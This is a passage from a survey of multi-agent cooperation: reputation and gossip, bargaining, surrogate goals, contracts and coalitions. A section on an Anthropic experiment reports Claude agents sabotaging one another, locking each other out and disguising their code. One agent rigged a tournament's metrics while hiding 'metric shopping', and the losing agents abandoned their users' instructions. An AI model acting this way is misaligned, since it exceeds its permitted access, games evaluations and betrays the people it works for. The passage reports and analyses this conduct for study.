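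This assumes that other agents act on what they know. If they refuse to cooperate with everyone, regardless of record, a good record brings no benefit, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

### Judging a refusal

The calculation also does not specify what counts as a bad record. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule called image scoring, in which helping raises an agent's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient is.

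Suppose a donor in good standing meets a known defector. Refusing saves the donor 1, but under image scoring it loses its good record, which at $q = 0.5$ is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A selfish donor will therefore help the defector, and will do so whenever $q > c/b$, the same condition that made helping worthwhile. If every donor reasons this way, defectors lose nothing by defecting. If donors refuse defectors anyway, they get bad records, others refuse them, and the damage from a single defector spreads.

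Richer rules take the recipient's reputation into account. The table shows how three rules judge a donor (with standing in its simplest form):

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

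Under the standing rule, a donor can refuse to help a defector, save 1 unit of payoff and keep its good record. Stern judging gives the donor a further reason to refuse, because helping a defector would earn it a bad record. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that excuse justified refusals and can keep cooperation stable in an evolving population.

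These rules work only if agents mostly agree about who is bad. Suppose A refuses to cooperate with D because it has heard that D defected. If B hasn't heard this, it sees A refuse an agent in good standing and lowers its opinion of A. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work which found that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when agents' opinions of one another are statistically independent. Gossip, the exchange of opinions about third parties, can bring those opinions back into agreement.

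### Learning how to judge

Theorists wrote all of these rules by hand. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) have agents learn their own. With their method, COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every agent, starting at 0. Nothing in the design fixes whether a high score is good. At each step:

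1. A gossip network $\psi$ combines the agent's own scores with those of its neighbours in a social network.
2. The policy $\pi$ picks an action using the combined scores, including an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
3. An interaction network $\phi$ updates the score of the partner the agent just played, using both agents' moves in their last two encounters.

Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce

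$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \hat{A}^t \log \pi\left(a^t \mid o^t,\; \phi(\psi(\xi, \xi_{\mathcal{N}}), \mathcal{H})\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the action $a$, $o$ is the agent's observation, $\xi$ and $\xi_{\mathcal{N}}$ are its own and its neighbours' scores, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the recent moves. The scores feed into the policy, so the learning signal from the environment's reward passes back through $\phi$ and $\psi$. An agent thus learns to judge others in whatever way leads it to better-paid actions, with no bonus for being well regarded.

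Song and colleagues first put one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In these tests, training also pulled the COOPER agent's scores towards its neighbours' average. In one test, the other agents defected by default but cooperated with any agent whose score exceeded 0.5. The COOPER agent cooperated until its own score passed 0.5. It also gave good scores to agents that cooperated back, and when it sat at a hub of the network, those scores spread until the others began cooperating among themselves. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperated unconditionally, since they would not retaliate.

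In self-play, ten COOPER agents started from scratch in a donation game with $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$. They cooperated most in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections. They cooperated less in small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and least in fully connected networks. Ordinary learners ended up defecting. Cooperation fell significantly without the gossip network and never emerged without the interaction network.

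The 72.6 percent cooperation rate in scale-free networks depended on the starting scores and the group size. It dropped to 38 percent when all scores started at 1 and to 56 percent when they started at −1. With the same amount of training, groups of 30 reached 39.8 percent and groups of 60 reached 33.6 percent. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip needs too many steps to cross a larger network.

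The norm that emerged in fully connected networks is very different from the leading eight. After cooperating, an agent lowers its partner's score by about 1, and after defecting it raises the score by about 1. It cooperates when the score is above −0.3 and defects when it is below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore cooperate, lower each other's scores, defect, raise the scores again, and repeat. Each averages a payoff of 0.1 per round, half of what it would get from constant cooperation.

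Song and colleagues argue that this norm is stable because an agent that defects once and then returns to it gains nothing. But in their simplified description, the score depends only on the judge's own last move. Others would still cooperate every second round with an agent that always defected, and it would average 0.25. If that description is accurate, agents that keep learning should eventually discover this. In scale-free networks, agents with few connections cooperated more steadily, but the equilibrium argument doesn't cover them.

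### Gossip in words

Language-model agents can praise or criticise one another in ordinary language, so they don't have to invent a meaning for their scores. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this kind of feedback with a system called the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN). Each agent's prompt describes it as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff. After a donor acts, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message to a public log. Later donors read the log and their own memories before deciding whether to help.

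The main experiment used nine agents, with $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99. No pair met twice, so an agent could not repay a partner directly. The prompt told agents either that the game would last exactly 36 rounds or that it would continue indefinitely, though the researchers stopped both versions after 36 rounds. The table gives the percentage of donor turns in which agents helped:

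| Model | Indefinite, no gossip | Indefinite, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model in the indefinite game. When the game had a known end, most models never cooperated, as backward induction predicts.

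Changing the discount factor gave a sharper test. Since every recipient reports, $q$ is effectively 1 if the reports are honest, and cooperation should require a discount factor of at least $c/b = 0.2$. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped at 0.1, helped 80 percent of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o mini always helped even at 0.1, which is below the threshold, so its high rates of helping are weak evidence that it was responding to incentives.

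Zhu and colleagues also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, where low quality was cheaper to produce and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, sellers chose high quality 11 percent of the time without reviews and 99 percent of the time with them.

The experiments were short, since each agent had only four turns as donor in the nine-agent game. Zhu and colleagues' proof that cooperation can be an equilibrium with public gossip also has a gap. In the proof, donors refuse anyone ever reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. A patient donor who meets a reported defector would therefore do better to help and avoid being reported, as under image scoring. Excusing justified refusals would remove that incentive. A written message can explain why a donor refused, but in ALIGN the refused agent writes it, and a defector has little reason to give a fair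 account.

Much of the benefit of words comes from their shared meaning. When Zhu and colleagues let recipients publish only a 0 or a 1 without agreeing what these meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 percent. Cooperation rose to 99 percent once the prompt stated that 1 was good. Some other models still cooperated less than they did with words, including Qwen3, at 36 percent compared with 69.

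### How far gossip travels

Deployed agents will also change whom they talk to. Wu studied reinforcement learners whose neighbours change constantly. Each agent uses fixed rules to form opinions from what it sees, then averages them with those of all agents within a chosen radius. A radius of zero keeps opinions private, and an infinite radius shares them with everyone.

In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents in randomly reshuffled groups of five, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, while agents without them always defected. This is weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than it seems, because Wu adds an agent's reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Among cooperators, a permanent defector would eventually get $3 - 1 = 2$ per round and a cooperator $2 + 1 = 3$, even if the others treated them both the same. The radius had little effect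 on how much agents cooperated.

Reputation mattered more in Harvest, where agents lose reputation for taking the last apples or for using the time-out beam on an agent in good standing. Using the beam on an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty, much like a justified refusal under the standing rule. With reputations, agents averaged more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without them. Agents reached this level even when they kept their opinions private, so most of the gain did not come from gossip. Gossip did make harvesting more sustainable and more consistent between training runs.

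Sharing opinions with everyone produced the highest returns but the least equality. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation among all the others may be timed out repeatedly and have little chance to recover. Gossip within a radius of 5 kept most of the gain in sustainability without this loss of equality.

### Lies, silence and new names

Wu assumes that agents report their opinions honestly. Simple averaging offers limited protection if they don't. If four agents rate another at 1 and one liar rates it at −1, the average is still 0.6, but three liars out of five would turn it negative. When Song and colleagues allowed COOPER agents to manipulate the scores they shared, cooperation fell from 72.6 to 47 percent. They propose, but have not tested, training agents against deceptive gossip or having each agent keep a trust score for every neighbour based on how well its past reports matched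 later observations.

ALIGN offers some evidence that language models can discount lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. The researchers attribute this to agents checking reports against their own experience. Letting donors report on themselves did more harm to cooperation. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini stayed above 90 percent cooperation, but Llama 4 Maverick fell from 94 to 15 percent, Kimi-K2 from 73 to 22, and Qwen3 from 69 to zero. Zhu and colleagues describe this as continued cooperation across most models, which is generous given that three of the eight largely stopped cooperating.

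A simpler problem is that recipients may not report refusals. If they report only a quarter of them and nobody else sees the refusals, $q$ cannot exceed 0.25, which is too low when $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. A selfish recipient also has little reason to report, because the warning mainly protects others. If reporting reduced its payoff even slightly, each recipient would prefer to leave it to somebody else, as with fines. ALIGN avoids this by requiring a message after every round and not deducting anything from the sender's payoff. Zhu and colleagues suggest studying costly sanctions triggered by gossip, but an agent would have to give up some of its own payoff to impose them.

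A defector may also be able to change its name. If a new identity costs $k$ and newcomers receive help like anyone else, an agent gains by refusing to help and then changing its name whenever $k < c$. Charging more than $c$ for an identity would remove the gain. Agents could instead withhold help from newcomers until they have helped someone, but honest newcomers would also go without help until then. All three research teams gave their agents permanent identities, so their results don't show how well either remedy would work.

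Even honest, complete records can become too long to use. ALIGN agents read the whole public log, which is manageable with 36 messages. If every pair among 1,000 agents met once, the log would contain 499,500 messages. Zhu and colleagues propose storing the log externally and retrieving only messages about the current partner, but they have not tested this at scale. Those messages might also be too little to judge a refusal fairly, since a donor would need to know whether the agent its partner refused was itself a defector.

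## Negotiating a compromise between conflicting goals

A good reputation gives an agent a reason to help others, but agents still need a way to decide what to do when they can't all get what they want. If they can communicate before they act, they may be able to negotiate a joint plan. Each agent keeps its own goal and accepts the plan only because it expects to do worse without one.

The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that some joint plan could produce. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can agree on any of the four outcomes, or agree to choose among them at random. The disagreement point is what each agent gets if negotiation fails. Here, both would defect and get 1 each. Each agent's payoff at the disagreement point is its fallback, and the agent has no reason to accept less.

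This still leaves many possible plans. Mutual cooperation gives both agents 3. If they cooperate one time in three and otherwise let the first agent exploit the second, the first averages about 4.3 and the second averages 1. Both plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no feasible plan gives one agent more without giving the other less. Two agents that both want a deal can therefore disagree about which one.

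### Splitting ten units

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed what is still the best-known way to choose. If a plan gives the agents $u_1$ and $u_2$, and their fallbacks are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible plan that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Suppose two agents can share ten units if they agree. If they don't, the first gets 4 and the second gets nothing. When the first agent takes $x$ units, the product of their gains over these fallbacks is $(x-4)(10-x)$. An equal split gives $1 \times 5 = 5$, and a split of 8 and 2 gives $4 \times 2 = 8$. The maximum is $3 \times 3 = 9$, when the first agent gets 7 and the second gets 3. Each agent then gets its fallback plus half of the six units that agreement adds.

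Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It always picks a Pareto-optimal plan, and it treats agents in identical positions identically. Removing plans that the agents would have rejected anyway doesn't change its choice, and neither does changing the units of one agent's payoffs. With generous rewards, a principal could gain by tripling its reported figures, but under this rule, tripling all of one agent's figures, including its fallback, triples the product for every plan and leaves the choice unchanged.

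Fallbacks matter a great deal, however. When two agents divide ten units, the first gets $(10 + d_1 - d_2)/2$, so raising its fallback by one unit raises its share by half a unit. An agent can also gain by threatening to lower the other's fallback:

| Situation | Fallbacks | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 4 and 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Second agent finds an alternative worth 2 | 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
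| Second agent threatens to cost the first 3 units, at no cost to itself | 1 and 0 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Same threat, but it would cost the second agent 1 | 1 and −1 | 6 and 4 |
| Same threat, but it would cost the second agent 3 | 1 and −3 | 7 and 3 |

A threat by the second agent improves its share only if carrying it out would hurt the first agent more than the second. The first agent must also believe the threat, but a selfish agent normally has no reason to carry out a threat that also hurts itself once negotiation has failed. The second agent can make the threat believable by committing to it in advance, but if negotiation then fails, both agents end up worse off than if it had made no threat.

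An agent may also lie about its fallback, a problem that *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) leaves for future work. If the first agent claims a fallback of 6 and the second believes it, the split becomes 8 and 2. If the second agent also claims a fallback of 5, no division of ten units can satisfy both claims, and negotiation fails even though both agents would have gained from a deal.

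Honest agents can fail too if they use different rules. The first might demand 7 because that is the Nash solution, while the second demands 5 because it considers an equal split fair. Their demands add up to 12, so they end up with 4 and nothing. (In groups of three or more, some members can also make a deal without the rest, which complicates what each can demand.)

### Merging two goals into one

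Two principals could avoid negotiating over every decision by building one agent to serve them both. The obvious design is an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their objectives, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, with the principals bargaining once over the weights. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this design by showing that, when the principals have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum with fixed weights.

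Critch showed that fixed weights can be inefficient when the principals' beliefs differ. Each principal judges a policy by its own forecast, so an efficient policy maximises $w_1E_1[U_1] + w_2E_2[U_2]$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are expectations under the two sets of beliefs. This total adds up contributions from everything the agent might observe, and each principal multiplies a contribution by the probability it gave to that observation. Once the agent has observed $o$, it should therefore choose the action $a$ that maximises

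$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, a]$$

The principal that gave the observation a higher probability gains weight. Suppose the weights start equal, and the first principal puts the chance of rain at 0.8 while the second puts it at 0.2. After rain, the weights are in the ratio $0.5 \times 0.8$ to $0.5 \times 0.2$, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to one. If both principals repeat their forecasts, a dry day makes the weights equal again, while a second rainy day moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

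The rule works like a bet. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An equal split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. No policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27.

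But Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be either colour, each of them gets 15 on average from the bet. Whatever the true chance of red, the bet produces a total value of 30, compared with 40 for sharing. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Critch's result is therefore a good account of what the two would agree to beforehand, but a weaker argument that the robot should carry out the bet.

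The result also assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Alice suspected that Bob had seen the cake, she would want his information before betting against him. Critch suggests that principals might trade weight for information, but he does not work out a procedure.

A principal that keeps losing bets may also want to leave the agreement. After ten rainy days with the same forecasts, the first principal's weight would be about a million times the second's, and the second would probably do better with an agent of its own. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on principals upholding the agreement after their bets are settled.

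The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only the first principal is Pareto-optimal, but the second principal wouldn't agree to it if they had a better fallback. The principals still have to bargain over how much each goal counts, and they may fail to agree.

### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Principals can try to reduce the damage from a failure in advance. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) considers a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a company leaves a market. The company could give its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the company cares about. For example, it could tell the agent to treat the rival burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as the advertising.

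The rival can now threaten to burn money instead. This threat costs the rival the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in, but if the agent refuses and the rival carries it out, the company loses nothing.

The rival has to believe that the agent will respond in the same way to both threats. Even then, the rival has no reason to switch from the original threat, since both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, although this could backfire if a rival doesn't understand the arrangement.

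Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) defines as a change to agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have bargained without it. In the paper's example, two countries claim the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to send troops. Both countries could instruct their commissions to decide instead whether to send an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions would face the same strategic choice as before, but a clash would no longer do any damage. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, so neither can exploit the other by sending troops.

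The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Agents must never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the others do, and they must play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Language-model agents could violate the second assumption, since their choices may depend on the game's description.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a numerical example based on Chicken, in which each agent either dares or swerves. The second agent can also concede, which gives the first agent a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. Without an agreement, the second agent would never concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. The agents agree to play a symbolic round of Chicken first, and its result determines what they do in the real game and who pays whom. For instance, if the first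 agent dares and the second swerves in the symbolic round, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays it 3 of the 8.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each dares with probability 1/6 before and after the agreement, but each agent's average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

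Reducing the harm from a collision without changing the other payoffs could lower the agents' average payoff by encouraging them to take more risks. If the collision payoff rose from −9 to −2, each agent would dare with probability 2/5, and the average payoff would fall to 2.2.

The agreement also works when agents disagree about what would happen without it. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5, so neither would accept a coin flip between 5 and 1. But both can accept the new game, because each of its outcomes is at least as good for both of them as the corresponding outcome in the old game.

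Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) bases such agreements on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player submits a program. If the players' default programs would produce an inefficient clash, programs that include a "renegotiation" step replace it with an outcome better for both.

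Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was equally likely to give in to both. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

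The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning. But the target could only give in or refuse, and no rival agent took part, so the results don't show whether a real rival would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threats.

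### Contracts with payments

Agents can also make cooperation worthwhile by agreeing on payments before they act. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation stage to the start of a Markov game. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies payments between agents that depend on the state of the world and everyone's actions. It can also include a payment for signing. If every agent accepts, the contract changes their rewards for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

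In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster's team used, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and its victim now get −1.5 each, and the payments cancel out if both defect. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both will sign because they expect −1 each with the contract and −2 without it.

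A gift differs from a contract because the giver makes no commitment before the other agent acts. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting cannot change a game's equilibria. Committing to an action isn't always enough either. In Cleanup, a selfish agent would not promise to clean the river for nothing, but it might accept a contract that pays for each piece of waste it removes.

Their main theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards. This excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The theorem states that every such equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the agents' total reward, under these conditions:

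- All agents observe the full state of the world.
- One fixed agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.
- Contracts can depend on every state and every agent's actions, and they always take effect.
- Payments can be as large as $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{max}$ is the limit on the reward in one step. With a limit of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100.

The proof depends on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing, so the proposer can offer them only what they would get by refusing and keep the rest. It then does best by making the total as large as possible. In the example with ten units, the first agent would propose to keep all 10. If the second agent made the offer, it would leave the first with 4 and keep 6. The Nash solution lies halfway between these two outcomes.

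Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. Allowing several agents to propose contracts would not necessarily fix it, because an agent may then use one contract to strengthen its fallback for the next negotiation, and the total reward can fall. Limiting the size of payments could make the division fairer but also reduce the total. The total includes only the rewards of agents in the game, so a contract between sellers to keep prices high would count as an improvement.

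The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game in which slow cars block an ambulance. Clearing the way delays the cars slightly but saves the ambulance a lot of time, so the cars have no reason to do it without payment.

With contracts, agents achieved the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma for all three group sizes. But in Cleanup and Harvest, ordinary learning algorithms often failed to find good contracts for larger groups. An agent can't tell what a contract is worth until everyone has learned how to behave under it, so a proposer may give up on a good one too early.

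Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) separates learning to act under a contract from learning to negotiate one. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts, which teaches them how to act and what to expect under each one. MOCA then freezes their behaviour in the game while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, Harvest and the traffic game, MOCA matched or outperformed a central controller trained to maximise the agents' total reward in every case except Harvest with two agents. There, selfish learners did best because two agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way. Even where MOCA outperformed the controller, it may not have found the best possible policy, because the controller had to choose actions for all the agents at once and had difficulty learning the larger games.

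The designers had also set many of the contract's terms in advance. In Harvest, for example, the contract fined agents for picking apples in sparse areas, and the agents chose only the size of the fine. Agents with less familiar problems would have to work out for themselves which behaviour to reward or fine. Their principals would also need someone to enforce the contract, whereas in these experiments the software made every payment automatically.

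### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Language-model agents may come into conflict without contracts or any agreed way to negotiate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with several of the company's Claude models. In each episode, three copies of the same model were instructed to convert a shared Python program, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

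Every model they tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own software to protect it. The researchers sorted the results into four categories:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the conflict by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue the conflict |
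| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or settle the conflict in another way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

About 118 of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some settlement within two hours.

In many of the successful episodes, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. The agents then apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but it was still aggressive in some episodes, where one agent locked the others out and restored their access later. A person whose systems were damaged in the meantime might not consider such an episode a success.

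It is also unclear how well these truces would carry over to groups of different models. All three agents in an episode were copies of one model, so an agent inclined to offer a truce probably faced others inclined to accept.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament in which they would build versions in all three languages, compare their performance and keep the winner. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After Rust won, the other two agents handed over control of the program and gave up on their users' instructions.

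### Whether an agent may give up its principal's goal

The users in these episodes had not agreed to a tournament. Agents that negotiate on people's behalf can make a deal that suits the agents but not the people they represent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses this problem by giving each outcome two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals.

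In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a scenic beach road. Each pair of numbers gives the payoff for the first car or passenger, then the second:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars prefer the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. The passengers would both do best, with 4 and 6, if the first car took the beach road and the second took the motorway. But the first car would refuse, because its own payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If the cars instead tossed a coin to decide which of them took the beach road, each car would average 4 and the passengers would average 3.5 and 4.5. Better bargaining between the cars helps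 the passengers here, but can't fully make up for the first car having the wrong objective.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when agents share their principals' preferences exactly and pursue them perfectly, the only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost the worst possible result. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two such agents will both defect, which leaves both principals worse off than if the agents had cooperated.

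This supports the view that an agent should be free to compromise. An agent that can never accept less than its principal asked for will often get less than it could have negotiated. Instructions also leave a lot unsaid: a user who asks for a program in Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to damage a colleague's computer to get it. An agent that backs down may therefore be following the user's wishes more closely than one that keeps fighting.

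The opposing view is that the goal belongs to the principal, and only the principal can give it up. Lawyers negotiate settlements, but their clients decide whether to accept them. An agent may not know how much its principal values the goal or what alternatives the principal has, so it can easily concede too much. If agents are willing to trade away their instructions, other agents will have an incentive to persuade them to do so. Anthropic describes a related tension between giving agents enough autonomy to resolve conflicts and keeping them under human oversight.

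The tournament shows how poor such a bargain can be. If each user valued getting their chosen language at 10, a fair contest would be worth about 3.3 to each, but Rust was almost certain to win this one, so it was worth close to nothing to the other two users. The tournament might still have been better than four hours of sabotage, but the agents could also have stopped and asked their users.

A reasonable rule would let agents pause a conflict without their principal's consent, since a pause is easy to reverse, but require that consent before they abandon a goal. For routine negotiations, the principal could give consent in advance by setting the lowest offer the agent may accept.

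Such limits also affect bargaining. In the example with ten units, suppose the second principal forbids its agent to accept less than 5 and makes this known. The first agent is better off accepting 5 than falling back on 4, so the second agent's share rises from 3 to 5. But if the first principal has already forbidden its agent to accept less than 7, the two agents cannot reach a deal.

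## Forming and leaving coalitions

An agent that can't reach a deal with one partner may reach one with another. The ability to threaten to leave strengthens its bargaining position, but its partners can make the same threat. A coalition is a group of agents that act together and divide what they gain. Whether it lasts depends on what its members could get elsewhere, including in new groups they could form.

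Cooperative game theory starts from a function $v$ that gives every possible coalition $S$ a value $v(S)$, the total its members can earn by working together. The theory leaves out how the members negotiate and assumes they can make binding agreements about how to divide the total.

### A division that no subgroup can improve on

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, earn nothing alone, but any two of them, or all three, earn a total of 90 by working together. They might be robots moving a crate that takes two to lift. A and B agree to take 45 each, which leaves C with nothing. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40. If A accepts, B is left with nothing and can offer C the same deal. If C accepts, A can then offer that deal to B. Whichever two agents pair up, the third can break up the pair with a better offer to one of them.

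A coalition of all three agents has the same problem. If each agent takes 30, any two receive 60 in total and could earn 90 by dropping the third.

Game theorists call a division stable in this sense if it belongs to the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s share of what all the agents earn together, the condition is

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \geq v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S$$

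Here, each of the three pairs must receive at least 90. Adding the three conditions counts each agent's share twice, so $2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \geq 270$, and the shares must total at least 135. The agents have only 90 to divide, so the core is empty.

If all three together earned 150, a split of 50 each would be in the core, because no pair would give up 100 to earn 90. The core is empty whenever the three earn less than 135 together, because the third member then adds too little for the group to give every pair at least the 90 it could earn alone.

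Agents can still cooperate when the core is empty, but something has to stop members from accepting a better offer, such as a contract, a penalty for leaving or a bad reputation for agents that leave. If agreements are binding, for example, the first pair to sign one keeps its 90.

### Shares based on what each agent adds

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total according to what agents contribute. Imagine that $n$ agents join the group one at a time and each receives the value it adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders of arrival:

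$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[\,v(S_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi(i))\,\right]$$

where $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of agents that arrive before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In the crate example, the second agent to arrive always adds 90 and the others add nothing. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 30.

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives a political version of the same game. In a parliament of 100 seats, two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern together, so the smallest party has the same opportunities to form a winning team as the others, and the Shapley value gives each party a third of the power.

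The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the full payoff among the agents while meeting three fairness conditions. Interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, and an agent's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

A fair division in this sense can still be unstable. Suppose A has the only key to the warehouse but needs help from B or C to move the crate. A now adds 90 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is $\frac{4}{6} \times 90 = 60$, and B and C get 15 each. But A and B then get only 75 together, and they could earn 90 without C. The only division in the core gives A all 90, because B and C can keep undercutting each other until both work for nothing.

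### When agents care who is in the group

In the crate game, agents can divide the money however they like. In other games they can't, because the membership of a group fixes what each member gets. A researcher's experience of a team, for instance, depends on the other members and not on how other teams are organised. Economists call this a hedonic game. Each agent has preferences over the groups it could belong to, and the outcome is a partition, which assigns every agent to exactly one group (possibly a group of one).

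A partition of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another existing group or be alone. The agent doesn't need anyone's permission to move. Individual stability is weaker because it rules out only moves that would leave nobody in the receiving group worse off. Core stability requires that no set of agents could form a new group that all of them prefer to their current ones.

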